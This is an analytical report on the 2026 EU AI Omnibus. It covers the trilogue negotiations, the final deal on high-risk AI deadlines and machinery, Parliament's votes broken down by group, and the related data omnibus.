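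None of these figures measures the cost of double regulation. Moving to Section B would spare a manufacturer only the duplicated work, because Parliament's plan kept the technical requirements that account for much of the expense. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, spoke of "up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs", which is more than seventy times the annual saving the Commission expected from the entire AI omnibus. Industry's complaint about overlap was plausible, but its numbers were not a reliable measure of its cost.

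### The failed talks of 28 and 29 April

Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 28 April for what they had planned as their last trilogue, the three-way negotiation over a law's final text. They already agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules, but the talks ended without a deal early the next morning, after about twelve hours. Cyprus, which chaired the Council, said only that it had not been possible to reach an agreement with Parliament.

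Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex reported that the talks broke down over Parliament's demand to move the product laws from Section A to Section B, which the Council resisted. But the Council was not united. People with direct knowledge of the talks told Reuters that "some countries" and some lawmakers had insisted on exempting industries that already had their own rules (Foo, 2026, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*).

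The failure put the postponement at risk, although none of the negotiators wanted the rules for stand-alone systems to start on 2 August. In their joint statement, the industry groups had asked for a separate law on the dates, like the one the EU adopted for its sustainability rules in 2025. Parliament had approved that law two days after agreeing to use its urgent procedure. The EPP called the AI Act delay urgent, but was now holding it up to win a concession on products.

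The Greens blamed the EPP for the breakdown. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, Kim van Sparrentak called it a "German EPP coup together with the far right at the highest level". The group alleged that Merz and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had given the orders, that Kokalari had delayed for hours, and that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had then proposed a two-week break. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' other negotiator, said the EPP had put exemptions for companies ahead of protecting women and children from nudifiers, and she also blamed "part of Renew".

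Kokalari replied that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act and that the negotiators needed more time. "The Council needs to show that they are serious about cutting bureaucracy," she said. Her reply, as Bracy quotes it, does not address the accusation about the far right.

No recorded vote supports that accusation. The Greens cite none, and the named accounts of an alliance come from van Sparrentak and Gregorová themselves, who were in a position to know as negotiators but were also the EPP's opponents. The groups to the EPP's right did favour the transfer and may well have backed Kokalari's refusal to give way, but the demand she was defending did not depend on their votes. In March, Parliament had voted separately on deleting Section A and approved it by 548 votes to 74, with 13 abstentions. Without the votes of the Patriots, ECR and ESN, it would still have had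 380 in favour, including 99 from S&D and 36 from the Greens, van Sparrentak and Gregorová among them.

They may have voted that way to honour the committee compromise, and a negotiator who supported a demand in March could still be ready to trade it away in April. The Greens could fairly criticise the EPP for refusing to compromise, but their claim of a far-right majority is much weaker. In the March roll call, the EPP also rejected several amendments that came mainly from MEPs to its right. One failed by 199 votes to 431, with one EPP member in favour, and another failed by 214 to 408, with only 20 EPP members in favour.

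### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators reached an agreement on 7 May. They planned to adopt it before the original rules took effect on 2 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

Only the Machinery Regulation moved from Section A to Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives the risk of overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act as the reason, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. For the press with the AI camera, the result is close to what Parliament had wanted. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main technical requirements for high-risk AI become part of the Machinery Regulation, which manufacturers then use as their primary framework. Makers of toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices remained directly subject to the AI Act.

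Manufacturers of the remaining Section A products may still get some relief. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where the product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify the products and duties concerned, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. This case-by-case approach fits the complaint about duplication better than a wholesale transfer does, but manufacturers have to wait for the Commission to act.

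The EPP also got much of what it wanted on safety functions. An AI system now counts as performing a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only optimises performance or assists the user does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. This helps manufacturers in every sector, so the EPP gained more from the deal than the transfer of a single law. However, the new test gives considerable weight to the provider's own description of its system's purpose.

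Parliament prevailed over the Council on AI literacy, and companies kept a duty to take supportive measures. The negotiators also combined the two versions of the nudifier ban and included child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell systems intended to produce either kind of material, or systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies with adequate safeguards thus kept the protection that the EPP had voted for in March. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material. The part on intimate images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, including video and audio, but not cartoons or anything made with the person's explicit consent.

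| Issue | Commission proposal | Parliament's position | Council's position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | After a Commission decision; at the latest 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same fixed dates | The fixed dates on which both institutions had agreed |
| AI in regulated products | Keep Sections A and B | Move all Section A laws to Section B | Keep Sections A and B | Move machinery only; Commission may limit duplicated duties for other products |
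| Registration of systems that providers judge not high-risk | End it | Keep it, with a shorter form | Keep it, with a shorter form | Not in dispute between Parliament and Council |
| AI literacy | Official encouragement only | Companies must support it | Official encouragement only | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | More firms may use it where "necessary" | More firms, only where "strictly necessary" | More firms, only where "strictly necessary" | More firms, only where "strictly necessary" |
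| Sexual images made with AI | No new ban | Ban on nudifiers, except where safeguards are effective | Ban on nudifiers and child sexual abuse material | Ban on both, with limits for providers that have adequate safeguards |

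## The final vote and its aftermath (June to December 2026)

The Internal Market Committee approved the deal on 2 June, and the full Parliament debated it on 15 June. The next day Parliament adopted the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law received 146 fewer votes in favour than Parliament's negotiating position had in March.

### Who voted for the law

The June figures below come from HowTheyVote.eu, and the last column repeats the March result for comparison.

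| Group | For | Against | Abstained | For in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 | 167 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 | 57 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 | 38 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | 9 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 | 74 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 | 83 |
| ESN | 0 | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | **423** | **57** | **174** | **569** |

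The EPP, S&D and Renew cast 338 of the 423 votes in favour. The three groups to the EPP's right had cast 182 votes for the March text, but they cast only 33 for the final law and made up 135 of the 174 abstentions. Most of the Greens voted for the law, although in April the group had accused the EPP of stalling the talks together with the far right.

The Patriots first tabled a motion to reject the deal, which failed by 135 votes to 468, with 51 abstentions, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots have 85 seats, so at least 50 of the 135 votes came from outside the group. Only six Patriots then voted against the law itself. Rejection would have been an odd result for a group that wanted lighter rules, because the original high-risk duties would have started on 2 August unless Parliament and the Council found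 another way to postpone them.

### The groups' reasons

Piotr Müller said in the debate that ECR would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots and ESN also thought the simplification did not go far enough. The retreat on products, where only machinery moved to Section B, probably explains much of their change of position since March. ECR had tabled amendments, but Parliament never voted on them because a majority backed the compromise.

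Renew had the same complaint, according to Pisonero Hernández, yet most of its members voted in favour. Its negotiator, Michael McNamara, defended the law in Parliament's press release, saying that it extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". He described the change on machinery as limited.

The Greens and The Left made the same criticism but mostly voted in opposite ways. Both groups saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Both also welcomed the ban on "nudifier" systems, which followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. But 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported the law, while 31 of the 41 members of The Left who voted opposed it. Members could not vote for the ban without also voting for the delay, so the Green votes are weak evidence that the group had come to support the delay.

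S&D had changed its position the most since November 2025, when it "firmly" opposed any delay. Pisonero Hernández records no explanation from the group. The ban and the duties that S&D had helped to save gave it reasons to vote for the package. Another reason was that, by mid-June, the original rules were due to start in less than seven weeks and firms still lacked many of the standards.

Speaking for the EPP, Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", which overstated what Parliament had done. The law postponed the high-risk rules and gave some providers a few extra months to mark AI-generated content, but most of the rest of the Act still applied from 2 August.

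National differences cut across the groups. Of the 73 French members who voted, seven voted in favour, nine voted against and 57 abstained, accounting for almost a third of all abstentions. Not all of the French abstainers were Patriots, since that group had only 51 abstentions across all countries, and they included Grégory Allione of Renew. They were not following their government, which had backed a partial delay in November 2025. German members backed the law by 66 votes to 11, with 13 abstentions. Support was strongest among Swedish members (19 of 21 in favour) and Czech members (17 of 19), whose governments had called for a delay early on.

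### Entry into force

The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), reports that Parliament and the Council signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July, the EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

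The postponement therefore took effect six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply. The failed talks in April had caused an eight-day delay. The institutions could probably have published the law faster if needed, but the EPP's refusal to settle in April still created a real risk for the companies the group wanted to help.

Two other deadlines fell on 2 December 2026. Generative AI systems on the market before August had to start marking their output by that date, which was between the dates Parliament and the Commission had wanted. Companies also had to make their systems comply by then with the ban on nudifiers and child sexual abuse material.

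### Whether the extra time will be enough

Parliament said in its press release that the delay was meant "to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place". A later date can't ensure that by itself, and according to White & Case, many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures that companies needed were still unfinished when the law entered into force.

The law does try to relieve the shortage of outside assessors. Some assessors already approved under a product law may now check high-risk AI for a transitional period while they wait for approval under the AI Act. Assessors can also use a single application to seek approval under both laws. These changes would have been useful even without a postponement.

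The Commission must also write guidelines to help makers of regulated products comply with as little extra work as possible, according to Parliament's summary of the adopted text. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. If a sandbox opens on that date, a firm with a stand-alone system will have only four months to use it before the firm's own deadline.

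By early December 2026, providers of stand-alone systems had just under a year left to comply, and makers of products had about twenty months. If the standards are late again, firms will have to comply without them or ask for another postponement. Parliament and the Council have shown that they will change the dates a few days before a deadline, which makes it riskier for a company to spend money preparing early. The Greens warned in 2025 that a delay would reward those who were slow, and this part of their objection still stands.

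### Reactions to the adopted law

White & Case welcomed the certainty of the new dates but advised companies that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". A recruitment firm, for instance, will have to manage risks, check its data and document its system in 2027 much as it would have in 2026.

According to the briefing, the narrower definition of a safety component offers more lasting relief, and businesses should reassess their systems because the new wording may justify treating some of them as not high-risk. Those systems would be permanently exempt from the high-risk duties. The softer duty on AI literacy also reduces a company's legal risk when an employee it has trained still knows too little.

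The final compromises probably reduced the savings. The Commission had expected its largest saving to come from ending the AI literacy duty, which survives in a weaker form. Its estimate did not include the changes for machinery, which may offset part of that reduction.

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported in July that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. The two complaints are compatible, because a manufacturer of lifts or medical devices still has to follow both the AI Act and the law covering its products, and a person rejected by hiring software has to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

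EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, objected that the omnibus had weakened the AI Act before its main safeguards fully applied. In *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), it also criticised the "weak evidence" and rushed process behind the package. The criticism of the evidence is fair. The Commission had prepared no impact assessment, and nobody could know from experience what the high-risk rules cost companies or how well they protected people, because the rules had never applied. EDRi's fears about harm from the delay are untested for the same reason.

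Philip Haynes, a public policy scholar at the University of Brighton, took a more neutral view. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written for a research project, he called the omnibus the first major revision of how the EU puts the Act into effect. He noted that the omnibus expanded restrictions on harmful uses while delaying and simplifying other duties.

### The data omnibus and the split in the EPP

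The other half of the November 2025 package, the data omnibus, was still under negotiation at the end of 2026. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and rules on cookies and on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for it. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them by their effect on privacy.

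The EPP also has a leading role here, since the industry committee chose Aura Salla, a Finnish EPP member, as its rapporteur in February 2026. Transparency International EU and other watchdogs asked for the appointment to be withdrawn, citing her history of lobbying for Meta, the owner of Facebook, against EU digital rules. Their letter is in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

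The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. They also added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Keeping the definition may disappoint the EPP's Lena Düpont, who had asked for a clearer one when the Commission published the package. A month later, on the proposal's first anniversary, a broad coalition including the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

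Parliament had not yet settled its own position on 7 December, when the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, a business federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that Parliament's negotiations on the Digital Omnibus had paused because of divisions inside the EPP. The federation almost certainly meant the data omnibus, because the AI omnibus had been law since July, and both Parliament's own page on the data proposal and White call the remaining file the "Digital Omnibus". The federation is not neutral, since it was promoting seven amendments with its Nordic counterparts, but it had no obvious reason to invent a dispute within a group that broadly shares its aims. The pause does not affect the new dates for high-risk AI.

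The EPP's relations with its usual partners had also worsened. On 25 November, S&D and Renew suspended talks on a coalition for the second half of Parliament's term after the EPP had again sided with the far right, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026). The talks had included a joint effort to re-elect Roberta Metsola as Parliament's president. There is no sign that the digital rules caused the break, but it could make a compromise with the centre harder. A divided EPP would also struggle to pass the data omnibus with the right instead. If every member voted and the three groups to its right were united, only 18 EPP members would need to switch sides to defeat that majority.
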